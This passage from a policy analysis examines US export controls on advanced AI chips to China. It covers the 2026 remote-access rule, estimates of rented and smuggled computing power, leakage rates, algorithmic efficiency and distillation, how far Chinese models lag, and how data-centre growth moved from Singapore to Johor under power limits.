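Under the second part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which it must do monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore ship chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian bank can't. Exempt companies must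 still follow the limit on Chinese customers.

BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Another provision of the rule makes it harder for chip designers in China and the five listed countries to have advanced chips made abroad, which also restricts one possible replacement for rented Nvidia chips.

The limit on remote access has one broad exception, for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that users see. This could help ByteDance and Alibaba a great deal, since much of their business depends on recommendations. The exception also makes the limit harder to enforce, because the same chips can train a language model, and an operator who relies on the exception needs to know what its customer is running.

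### The first weeks

Suppliers reacted before the 90 days ended. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in Chosun Biz, a South Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

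AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the rule came out. At the price per chip in Tencent's deal, that would pay for about 157,000 Blackwells, or around 360,000 H100e, which is more than a third of what IFP thought China was renting in 2026. Much of this business was probably still being planned, though, so the delays and cancellations would reduce the growth expected in 2027 more than the amount that Chinese companies already use.

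The $12.58 billion is an upper limit on lasting damage, because it includes delayed deals as well as cancelled ones. BIS reviews applications case by case, and some delayed projects may get licences. Shipments already on their way on 19 November can also arrive without a new licence until 21 December, if they meet certain conditions.

The halted shipments are an even worse measure of how much Chinese companies have lost. Every non-American buyer in the four countries now needs a licence, including those with no Chinese customers, and a supplier that is unsure about the rules may stop all deliveries. The rise in B300 rental prices inside China is better evidence, because it suggests some customers had already started looking for replacements at home.

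Garcia Herrero lists several signs that would show whether Chinese tenants are leaving: rental rates, Malaysia's imports of servers, cancelled leases, US licence approvals, and whether large American cloud companies take over the empty space. If they do, the region's data centres could stay full even after Chinese developers lose access.

### Where the demand may go

Developers will gain little by moving from Malaysia to another foreign country. Unlike a carbon price, which applies only within a country's borders, the new limit applies to the customer wherever the chips are. Garcia Herrero notes that deals in Japan are already under review and that the rule may cover ByteDance's data centres in Finland. A small country could still ignore the limit, but it would risk losing its own supply of chips.

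The United States is the exception because BIS controls exports, and a sale to a company operating inside the country isn't an export, even if the company's parent is foreign. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026 that BIS therefore had few tools to restrict remote access to American data centres. In December, after the new rule took effect, Nanos and colleagues pointed out that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

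A rule that stops Chinese developers from renting chips only in other countries gives them a reason to try renting in the United States, where there is far more capacity. King attributes about 80% of the AI chips sold since 2022 to cloud companies with headquarters in the United States, although some of their data centres are abroad. If Chinese developers moved 500,000 H100e of rentals from Malaysia to Texas, the leakage rate would be 100%, because the rule would have moved the rentals without reducing them.

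A shift on that scale doesn't seem likely soon. New American data centres take time to build and need scarce electricity, and the largest US cloud companies can sell all their capacity to American customers. American courts and politicians could also act directly against a Chinese company's training runs in the US. But Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts, and renting existing capacity takes much less time than building.

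Congress could close this loophole with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Tang and Tran say the bill is meant to cover some foreign access to computing power hosted in the United States. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, but in early December it still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature. The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. If the bill isn't enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters would have to reintroduce it.

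SemiAnalysis expects some Chinese developers to move training back to China and keep inference overseas. This would fit the new threshold, because inference for one user needs only a few chips at a time and so can run on much smaller clusters than training. A Chinese company with customers in Brazil or Indonesia also has a good reason to run inference near them. The scarce Nvidia chips inside China would then be free for training.

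Chinese chips can't replace much of the rented capacity yet. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a rival chip from Cambricon perform 55% to 75% below the H100. SMIC also has to divide its factory capacity between these chips and chips for phones and cars. Huawei says its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, will be available in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The earlier release will help only if Huawei can get enough memory to make the chip in large numbers.

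Developers who can no longer rent restricted chips can still buy smuggled ones, and they become more willing to pay the high prices. If those prices rise further while shipments through Southeast Asia stay low, that would be good evidence that the rule is working. If smugglers instead find more supply, developers will have regained some of their access to restricted chips, but at a higher price.

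### The case against closing the gap

Some people who support chip controls in general argued for leaving the gap open. The Carnegie Endowment suggested that Washington might have had strategic reasons to leave cloud access alone, because renting let the US government see what Chinese technology companies were doing, kept customers for American chips and cloud services, and left Washington able to threaten to restrict access later.

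The argument about visibility is reasonable in principle, since a cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, while nobody outside China can see that for a server in Shenzhen. But the US government doesn't seem to have used this information very often. King found that the providers don't report Chinese use, which is why the estimates differ by a factor of thirteen. ChinaTalk argued that the government needed a system for identifying cloud customers even if it never intended to block them. The new rule may partly do this, since operators must investigate who owns and controls their customers.

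The argument that renting gives Washington leverage is stronger. Washington can cut off access to a rented chip by pressuring its owner, but it can't do this with a smuggled chip or an Ascend. If China had depended on rented chips for a third of its computing power in 2027, it would have been more vulnerable than if it had spent the preceding years building its own. But cutting developers off later wouldn't take away the models they had already trained on rented chips. The threat also loses value over time if Washington never carries it out. BIS has kept some leverage by reviewing licences individually, because it can offer access as well as remove it.

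The commercial objection to the new rule is that it will push Chinese buyers permanently to Chinese suppliers. Huawei might eventually serve developers who lose their rental contracts, and a developer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's Ascend chips has less reason to return to Nvidia. The rule probably does strengthen the incentive to switch. In the short run it can't shift many sales, because Huawei is already selling about as many chips as its memory supply allows. Beijing was also pushing companies towards domestic chips well before November. The objection will carry more weight if Chinese memory production grows quickly in 2027 and 2028.

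People debating this in the US tend to leave out the costs to Southeast Asia. Only 16% of the region's data center capacity belongs to companies that built it for themselves. The rest is in buildings whose owners rent out space, and those owners and their banks planned around tenants who may now leave. US private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators and were considering selling all four. A sudden loss of tenants would lower the price they could get.

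China can also retaliate, because it dominates the supply of rare earths and other critical minerals, which manufacturers of electronics and weapons need. Its trade truce with the United States runs out on 10 January 2027, five weeks before the deadline for data centres. Negotiators could still trade looser chip rules for mineral supplies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares this kind of transactional policy with strict enforcement and describes a middle path as more likely than either. Washington could take that path without amending the rule, by approving more licences.

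## How much of the chip restriction survives

Chinese developers get their computing power from legal imports, Chinese chipmakers, smugglers and foreign data centres. In 2026, ChinaTalk estimated the total from all four at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central estimate is about a seventh of the 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned a much lower share of the world's AI computing power, just over 5% at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. The two figures differ mainly because Epoch AI leaves out several sources that ChinaTalk includes.

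| Source | H100e | 90% range | In Epoch AI's 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Yes |
| Huawei chips | 700,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million for all Chinese chips | Yes |
| Other Chinese chips | 200,000 | (as above) | No |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | 190,000 to 1.3 million | No |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | No |

Legal imports and Huawei chips come to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8% of the world total, so the two estimates agree where they overlap. They aren't independent there, because ChinaTalk took many of its figures from Epoch AI. Even with every source included, China has little more than half as much computing power as Google, which owns around 5 million H100e by Epoch AI's estimate.

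The total overstates what China can use for training. Nearly half of the legal imports, measured in H100e, are H20s, which are poor training chips. The total also leaves out H200s, because orders for them were still pending when ChinaTalk did its count. If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong, China's computing power would rise by about a fifth.

ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances takes time. This seems wrong, because the chips in a run exchange data mostly with each other and rarely with computers in China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that, according to the White House, the Beijing developer Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on banned chips in Thailand.

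### Counting the work instead of the chips

A second ChinaTalk estimate starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do. Its author compared notes with the author of the chip count only after both had finished. The calculation goes as follows:

- Answering users, ranking videos, analysing surveillance footage and other inference would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
- Inference chips in service are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs 431,000 H100e.
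- Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, this needs another 128,000 H100e.
- Together that makes about 558,000 H100e. If this is only 20% of all the chips China has acquired, the total is 2.8 million.

The match with the chip count is less convincing than it looks, because the last step multiplies the result by five, assuming from conversations and common estimates that only 20% of the chips are in use. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The 20% figure allows for chips in transit, in reserve or between jobs, but so much spare capacity is hard to reconcile with Chinese developers' complaints about shortages.

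A Chinese government figure is another rough check on ChinaTalk's count, which is 1.8 million H100e without the rented chips. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to an official speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million quadrillion operations a second at the end of 2025. If those are 16-bit operations, this equals about 1.6 million H100s.

### A rough leakage rate

For the chip controls, the leakage rate is the number of chips smuggled or rented because of the controls, divided by the number of legal imports the controls prevented. Smuggled and rented chips total 1.48 million H100e. Chinese chips count as substitution rather than leakage, because the controls don't prohibit China from making its own.

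It is difficult to estimate how many foreign chips China would have bought without the controls. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, found that US companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. If the United States and China were the whole market, those ratios would give China a sixth or an eleventh of the world's chips. The table also includes a more generous case, which assumes a share of a quarter.

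| China's share of world chips without controls | Legal imports lost (H100e) | Leakage rate | Leakage rate if half the rentals would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-eleventh | 1.4 million | 109% | 71% |
| One-sixth | 2.9 million | 51% | 34% |
| One-quarter | 4.5 million | 33% | 21% |

A share of one-eleventh is probably too low, because the controls had already held down Chinese spending by 2025. A leakage rate of 109% would also mean the controls gave China more foreign computing power than free trade would have. The other two assumptions give rates between 21% and 51%. Even one-sixth may be too low, since the controls began in October 2022. A higher share would lower the leakage rate.

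The estimate of rented chips matters almost as much. If China would have bought a sixth of the world's chips, ChinaTalk's range for rentals gives a leakage rate between 37% and 78%. Some of the Huawei chips arguably count as leakage too, because they used TSMC's dies. Including half of them would raise the leakage rate from 51% to 64%.

Chinese chips replaced part of the remaining loss. At a share of one-sixth, smuggled, rented and Chinese chips together replaced all but 17% of the lost imports. At a share of one-quarter, they replaced all but 47%. These figures assume that the controls led to every Chinese chip and every rental. If half of each would have existed anyway, 51% of the restriction survives at a share of one-sixth and 69% at one-quarter.

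These figures describe the controls before the remote-access rule of November 2026. If that rule eventually ended all the rentals and nothing replaced them, the leakage rate at a one-sixth share would fall from 51% to 16%. More smuggling, renting inside the United States or faster Chinese production could offset some of that drop.

### Software as a substitute for chips

A developer can also get more out of the chips it has by improving its training methods. Researchers often combine the two in a single quantity:

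*Effective computation = physical computation × algorithmic efficiency*

Physical computation is the number of FLOP in a training run. Algorithmic efficiency is the number of FLOP an older reference method would need for the same result, divided by the number the new method needs. If efficiency rises sixfold, a developer can match an old run of 10²⁶ FLOP with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates the current rate of algorithmic progress at roughly sixfold a year. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the US developer Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to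 train, and public estimates of that number had typically been too high.

On Kaplan's figures, a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s. The chips in China are equivalent to about sixty times that many. Even allowing for weaker chips and the inference they handle, a large Chinese company should be able to find enough for one run. People who fear that China will run out of chips for a single frontier model assume that the largest runs will keep growing fivefold a year, but Anthropic's experience suggests that a frontier model doesn't always need that much growth in compute. The shortage is more likely to slow the experiments before a run, the generation of training data, and the service to users afterwards.

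### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer that got around the chip controls with better software. It reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, equivalent to 2,000 chips running for 58 days. At 40% utilisation, that is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the 10²⁶ FLOP run. Like Ant Group's Ling-Plus, V3 uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the computation.

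In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the British think tank Chatham House attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data (training text that models write) rather than access to the most advanced chips.

V3 isn't a good test of training without advanced chips, though, because the H800 is worse than the H100 only in its slower links between chips. DeepSeek showed that a capable team could work around that limit. The reported hours also cover only one production run, not the failed experiments. ChinaTalk's workload estimate adds 50% to DeepSeek's figure because ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese developers understate their computing use. Understating it would make them look more efficient and draw less attention to their chips.

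### Does efficiency cancel the restriction?

Better training methods multiply the effective computation a developer gets from its chips. Suppose an American developer has seven chips for each one that a Chinese developer has, and both adopt a method six times as efficient. The American developer can now do what would have taken 42 chips with the old method, and the Chinese developer what would have taken 6. The Chinese developer can train models it couldn't train before, but it still has a seventh of its rival's effective computation.

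If the rule is meant to keep one capability out of China, such as a model that can break into well-defended computer networks, efficiency gains will undo the restriction fairly quickly. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a result that takes 29,000 H100s and 100 days now would take about 4,800 H100s for the same period next year and 800 the year after. The 800 is close to the 760 H100s that a foreign data centre can provide to Chinese companies without a licence under the November rule. To keep the same result out of reach, BIS would have to cut its threshold by five-sixths every year.

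If the aim is to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, efficiency gains weaken the chip restriction much less, and they may help American developers more. Finding better methods takes many experiments, and American developers have more chips to run them on. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he gives algorithms most of the credit for recent progress. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers also publish many of their methods, so American companies can use them on much larger clusters, while the leading American companies keep most of theirs secret.

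Scarcity does give Chinese developers a stronger reason to economise. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) describes work by Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, who contrast American companies that use plentiful Nvidia chips to push performance as far as possible with leaner Chinese companies that may give up some performance. But an American company could adopt the leaner approach whenever chips became its main constraint, while Chinese companies would need more chips to do what the American ones do.

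A simple calculation turns the difference in chips into a delay. Suppose both sides learn about new methods at the same time and increase their chips at the same rate, with one side always having *R* times as many. The other side reaches the same effective computation later by:

*Lag in years = ln R ÷ (ln g + ln h)*

Here *g* is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency and *h* is the yearly growth in chips. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. If efficiency grows sixfold and the number of chips doubles each year, the lag is:

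*ln 7 ÷ (ln 6 + ln 2) ≈ 0.78 years, or 9.4 months*

If efficiency grows only threefold, the lag is 13 months. The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that all national capacity goes into comparable training runs. But it shows how a very effective restriction on chips could delay models by less than a year. In the sixfold case, halving China's chips would add only 3.3 months to the lag.

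### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Chinese developers can also save computation by distilling American models, which means asking a stronger model many questions and training their own model on the answers. American developers routinely distill their own large models into small ones, but their terms of service prohibit rivals from distilling those models.

Distillation saves chips because the first developer has already done the computation needed to find good answers. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model may make hundreds of attempts at a hard problem before one succeeds, and a rival can collect the successful answer with a query. In his Council on Foreign Relations interview, McGuire said that companies can avoid a significant part, but not all, of an expensive training process at almost no cost. The rival still needs chips to train its own model, and more chips to run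 it for customers.

Training on American models' outputs seems to be widespread in China. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of these outputs. US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts cited in Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) said this wasn't the only explanation for the companies' progress.

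The evidence against individual models is harder to judge. McGuire notes that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude and has a similar style to Anthropic's models. Distillation could explain this, but a model could also pick up some of this behavior from Claude's answers on public web pages.

Distillation is more limited than the other substitutes because a developer can copy only what its rival has released. It can help the developer stay close behind but does little to help it overtake. American companies can also restrict access to their models' outputs without waiting for a government rule. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation just as the new limit on remote access took effect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the combination delayed GLM-5.5, the next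 flagship model of the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and held up work at DeepSeek.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In the newest general estimate, Wang puts American developers six to nine months ahead. Later in November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the new restrictions could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

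Government tests give more precise figures for individual models. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models before and after release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports their joint assessment of K3. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models that anyone can download with the best closed ones. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro across several fields. DeepSeek's own estimate, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, is more favourable. Epoch AI has the longest series, an index that combines many benchmarks.

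| Date | What the estimate covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Chinese developers in general (Wang) | 6 to 9 |
| July 2026 | Chinese developers in general (McGuire) | 6 to 8 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, hacking skills only (UK AISI and CAISI) | about 6 |
| 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking skills only (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | 8 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 3 to 6 |
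| Since 2023 | Best Chinese models on Epoch AI's index | 7 on average (4 to 14) |

Most of these figures are between four and nine months, with no clear trend, though UK AISI found that the gap in hacking skills narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) have been an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026. This is a different comparison, because a company in any country can release an open-weight model.

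Some reports measure the gap in test scores instead, which makes it look much smaller. The Stanford AI Index put it at 2.7% in April 2026, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave about 3% in October. These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a series. On a test that the best models have nearly mastered, a gap of 3% can represent many months of progress.

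### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Goujon and colleagues report that China's leading model companies have repeatedly named limited access to computing power as a core constraint on competing at the frontier. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, by a writer who toured several of these companies, reaches the same conclusion. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry.

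Moonshot has given the most specific forecast. It usually releases a major model every six months, and it expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The formula above predicts a much smaller effect for China as a whole. Losing all rented chips, which make up 36% of ChinaTalk's total, would add only about two months to the national lag. Moonshot probably depends on rented chips far more than the average Chinese company.

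These companies have some reason to exaggerate their chip shortages. Complaining can help them get subsidies and scarce domestic chips, and it makes their models look more impressive. But the complaints fit the evidence on prices, since few buyers would pay over five times the US price for a server if they already had enough chips.

### Does denying chips still matter?

Chatham House argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, because demand makes the controls hard to enforce and developers keep finding ways to improve models without more computing power. In *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, similarly compares denying chips to a speed bump. He thinks using AI in factories, government and the military matters more than training benchmarks, and that a country can do this with weaker chips if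 it has enough of them.

Hsu's distinction between training and use is sensible, but chips still matter. Chinese chips are scarce as well as weak, and widespread use of AI would require many of them. Goujon and colleagues make this point about China's official target for AI to reach 70% of its economy by 2027. AI agents doing long tasks for millions of companies would require a huge expansion of data centres.

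A colleague of Hsu's at the Hudson Institute takes the opposite view, that computing power is likely to be decisive because frontier AI increasingly benefits from scale. McGuire's work supports the claim that the hardware gap is growing, but he doesn't claim that Chinese models are falling further behind. In July 2026 he said China was staying six to eight months behind, partly by relying more on American technology. But the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis of DeepSeek V4 suggests that the gap in models may be widening too.

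The best evidence that something has offset the chip shortage comes from comparing the spending gap with the measured lag. Between 2022–23 and 2025, the ratio of American to Chinese spending on data centres doubled. If the ratio of chips had doubled too, the formula would predict three to five more months of delay, but the lag stayed about the same or shrank. Goujon and colleagues attribute this to better algorithms, distillation, smuggling and loopholes in the controls, but don't estimate how much each contributed. Part of the change in spending is also misleading, because chips that ByteDance rents in Malaysia appear in another company's accounts.

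The view that chips no longer matter is hard to defend, since several of those explanations involve getting American chips anyway. Chinese models stayed close while their developers could still rent Blackwells abroad, so data from before November 2026 can't show how close they can stay without those chips.

### Why chips don't explain the whole lag

Epoch AI's index starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it has no earlier period for comparison. Chinese developers might have been several months behind even with free access to chips. Many of the best AI researchers from China work in the United States, which Wang attributes to higher salaries and a larger supply of computing power. Export controls directly affect only the supply of computing power.

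Chinese developers also have less money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Startups have far less. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, which would pay for about 5,900 Blackwells for a year at the US cost of ownership. But Z.ai's market value rose about tenfold after it went public in January 2026, so it can probably raise much more. The effects of limited money and limited chips are also hard to separate, because investors have less reason to fund a data centre that can't get chips.

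Other factors distort the measurement itself. Comparisons based on public models miss those that American companies keep for internal use. AMAC's *Is China Falling Behind in the Chip Wars?* quotes Tang Jie, the co-founder of Z.ai, as saying that the gap "could be widening" for this reason. The measured lag also rises and falls with release dates. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its measured lag can grow by several months between releases even if its research is keeping pace.

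Distillation distorts the lag in the other direction by making Chinese models look closer to American ones than Chinese chips and research alone could bring them. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips and distilled answers. They want to know whether China could catch up if American companies slowed down. A developer that relies heavily on distillation would then have fewer new models to learn from, so a seven-month lag wouldn't necessarily mean it could catch up in seven months.

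## Moving or repowering data centres when electricity is limited

Grid operators and local governments can limit AI development by refusing to supply power or issue building permits. A developer who can't get enough power in one place can build somewhere else, generate electricity on site, split a training run across several smaller sites, or buy chips that do more computation per watt.

### What a developer will pay for power

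Electricity makes up about 7% of the yearly cost of Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data centre. The other costs come to $7.9 billion a year, or about $1.12 for each kilowatt-hour the site uses. That is more than thirteen times the price of the electricity.

Leaving a finished site idle for a year would waste $7.9 billion, while paying triple for power over the chips' five-year life would cost an extra $5.9 billion. A developer whose chips are already installed would therefore rather pay triple than wait a year for a cheap grid connection.

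Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that US requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. A developer can delay buying chips until the power is ready, but then its rivals train first.

### More computation from the same power

Installing newer chips is the simplest way to add computing power when electricity is capped, because the developer doesn't need a new site. Replacing H100s with Blackwells at a 100-megawatt site would raise the site's computing power by about three-quarters. At Epoch AI's figure of $3 million for a rack of 72, the new chips would cost about $1.4 billion.

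Replacing chips with more efficient ones adds only limited computation when the electricity supply is fixed. Between the A100 in 2020 and Blackwell at the end of 2024, the power needed for a given rated speed fell by about 25% a year. The same electricity therefore supports about a third more computation each year, while the computation used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year.

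Older buildings may also be unable to cool the new chips. In *AI and climate considerations*, a policy paper from the Malaysian think tank ISIS, Zaikariah and Loo put a traditional data centre at 5 to 10 kilowatts per rack and an AI data centre at 60 or more. Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwells draws 145 kilowatts. Chinese developers can't legally buy Blackwells, so a power cap would hurt them more than it would hurt American rivals. They are unlikely to face both limits in China, where electricity is plentiful, but Chinese companies building abroad could.

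### Singapore's pause and Johor's growth

Singapore is the clearest documented case of a government limiting data centres and a neighbouring country receiving them. Lim reports in *Thirsty, Tired, Wired* that Singapore's data-centre capacity grew from about 200 megawatts in 2015 to over 1,000 in 2020. Data centres were using about 7% of the country's electricity, and in 2019 the government stopped approving new ones.

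The government partly lifted the pause in January 2022. iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* describes a limit of 60 megawatts a year and a strict efficiency test, under which a new site could use at most 1.3 watts in total for each watt that reached its computers. In July 2023 Singapore awarded around 80 megawatts to four applicants, including Microsoft and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance (The Star's *South-East Asia emerges as global data centre hot spot* (2024)). In May 2024 it announced at least 300 megawatts more.

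Operators had meanwhile started building in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from the regional economic research office AMRO, puts Johor's capacity in 2020 at almost zero. Later figures come from two market research firms, Knight Frank and DC Byte. Knight Frank's *Data Centre Research Report* (2023) covers the early growth, and TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026) gives Knight Frank's newest count. DC Byte's counts are in its *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone* (2025) and *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025), and Lim cites the firm's unpublished research for two more dates. All of these figures measure live capacity, the power available to computers in working data centres.

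| Date | Johor's live capacity (megawatts) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | almost zero | AMRO |
| 2021 | 10 | Lim |
| April 2023 | 14 | Knight Frank |
| January 2025 | 397 | DC Byte |
| July 2025 | 487 | DC Byte |
| End of 2025 | over 900 | Lim |
| August 2026 | 1,110 | TechRepublic |

Johor took between three and a half and five years from the start of the pause to build significant data centre capacity, depending on what counts as significant. In April 2023, more than three years after the pause began, it had only 14 megawatts running and another 173 under construction. It then added more than 380 megawatts in 21 months. By August 2026 it had almost caught up with Singapore's 1,118 megawatts.

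The jump in late 2025 looks suspiciously large. DC Byte counted 324 megawatts under construction in July, and finishing all of it would have brought Johor to only 811 megawatts. Operators may have fitted out other empty buildings within a few months, or the two counts may define live capacity differently.

Construction is too quick to explain most of the lag. One Johor operator used prefabricated parts to finish a data centre in eight months, and Lim reports that Chinese operators can complete a project in nine to twelve months. Most of the delay probably came before construction, in steps such as finding land, arranging power and deciding that Johor was a safe choice. Lim quotes Paul Mah, a Singapore-based commentator, who credits a 10-megawatt data centre that the government-linked company Keppel built in 2021 with showing other operators that Johor was safe.

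Operators that moved to Johor paid less for electricity, which costs 13 to 17 Singapore cents per kilowatt-hour there and about 30 in Singapore. They had stayed in Singapore for its undersea cables, skilled workers and closeness to customers. A data centre more than 50 to 100 kilometres from its users can noticeably slow an app such as TikTok, so operators favoured Johor over cheaper places further away. An AI developer choosing a site for training doesn't need to be that close to users.

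### Malaysia tightens in turn

Johor began restricting data centres about three years after Keppel's arrived. In June 2024 the state set up a vetting committee, which refused four of 14 applications in its first five months (Malay Mail, 2024). Some applicants had picked places without enough water or power. More applicants succeeded later, once they understood the process (The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*, 2025).

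A new Malaysian electricity tariff in July 2025 could raise data centres' electricity bills by 10% to 14%, according to AMRO. That would add only about 1% to the total cost of an AI data centre, because electricity is a small share of it. Late in 2025 the state of Johor banned two categories of data centre that need up to 50 million litres of water a day, as Jim and Azhar reported for Reuters in July 2026. In February 2026 around 50 people protested at a construction site in the south of the state, the first demonstration of its kind in Malaysia.

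That month Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia had for nearly two years been restricting new data centres unrelated to AI. Ismail (2026), in *Malaysia is saying No the wrong types of Data Center*, interprets this as a sign that the government has learned what the country's land and power are worth and now rations them. The policy may help AI developers, since it reduces competition for scarce electricity.

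Malaysia's restriction on data centres may not keep many of them away. Zaikariah and Loo argue that the country can't enforce it in practice, because neither the government nor a building's operator knows what the tenants' computers are doing. An operator can describe a planned video-hosting site as an AI data centre, and officials have no good way to check.

Malaysia has also had to deal with operators who reserve much more power than they use. In December 2024, 38 projects had agreements for up to 5,900 megawatts but were drawing 405. Lim reports that operators in Johor must now use at least 85% of the power they declared or pay a penalty. Even so, in November 2026 Malaysia's investment minister put the combined maximum demand of the country's 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts, according to *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026). AMRO puts the total generating capacity of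 Peninsular Malaysia, where nearly all of the data centres are, at 27,000 megawatts, so most of the 23,500 must be for buildings that are unfinished or mostly empty.

The restrictions haven't stopped the growth. Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all approved investment. But the growth may move again if Johor becomes too difficult, and a property analyst told Jim and Azhar that he was already getting more enquiries about Thailand.

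### Did the growth move, or would it have happened anyway?

The law firm White & Case says in *What is propelling Malaysia’s data centre boom?* that Johor captured growth that would otherwise have stayed in Singapore. A rough calculation supports part of this. Singapore added about 160 megawatts a year between 2015 and 2020. At that rate it would have added another 960 by 2026, but it added only about 120, a shortfall of around 840. Johor gained about 1,100 over the same period. If Singapore's pause caused all of Johor's growth, the leakage rate (Johor's gain divided by Singapore's shortfall) would be about 130%.

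A leakage rate above 100% suggests that some of Johor's growth had other causes, as does its timing. Most of the growth came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which led to what Fortune (2025) calls a new investment frenzy. AMRO also credits cheap power, tax breaks and Malaysia's neutrality between the United States and China. If the pause caused half of Johor's growth, the leakage rate would be 65%, close to the 70% estimated for a Danish carbon tax. However, without the pause, Singapore might have grown faster than 160 megawatts a year once the AI boom began, which would lower the rate.

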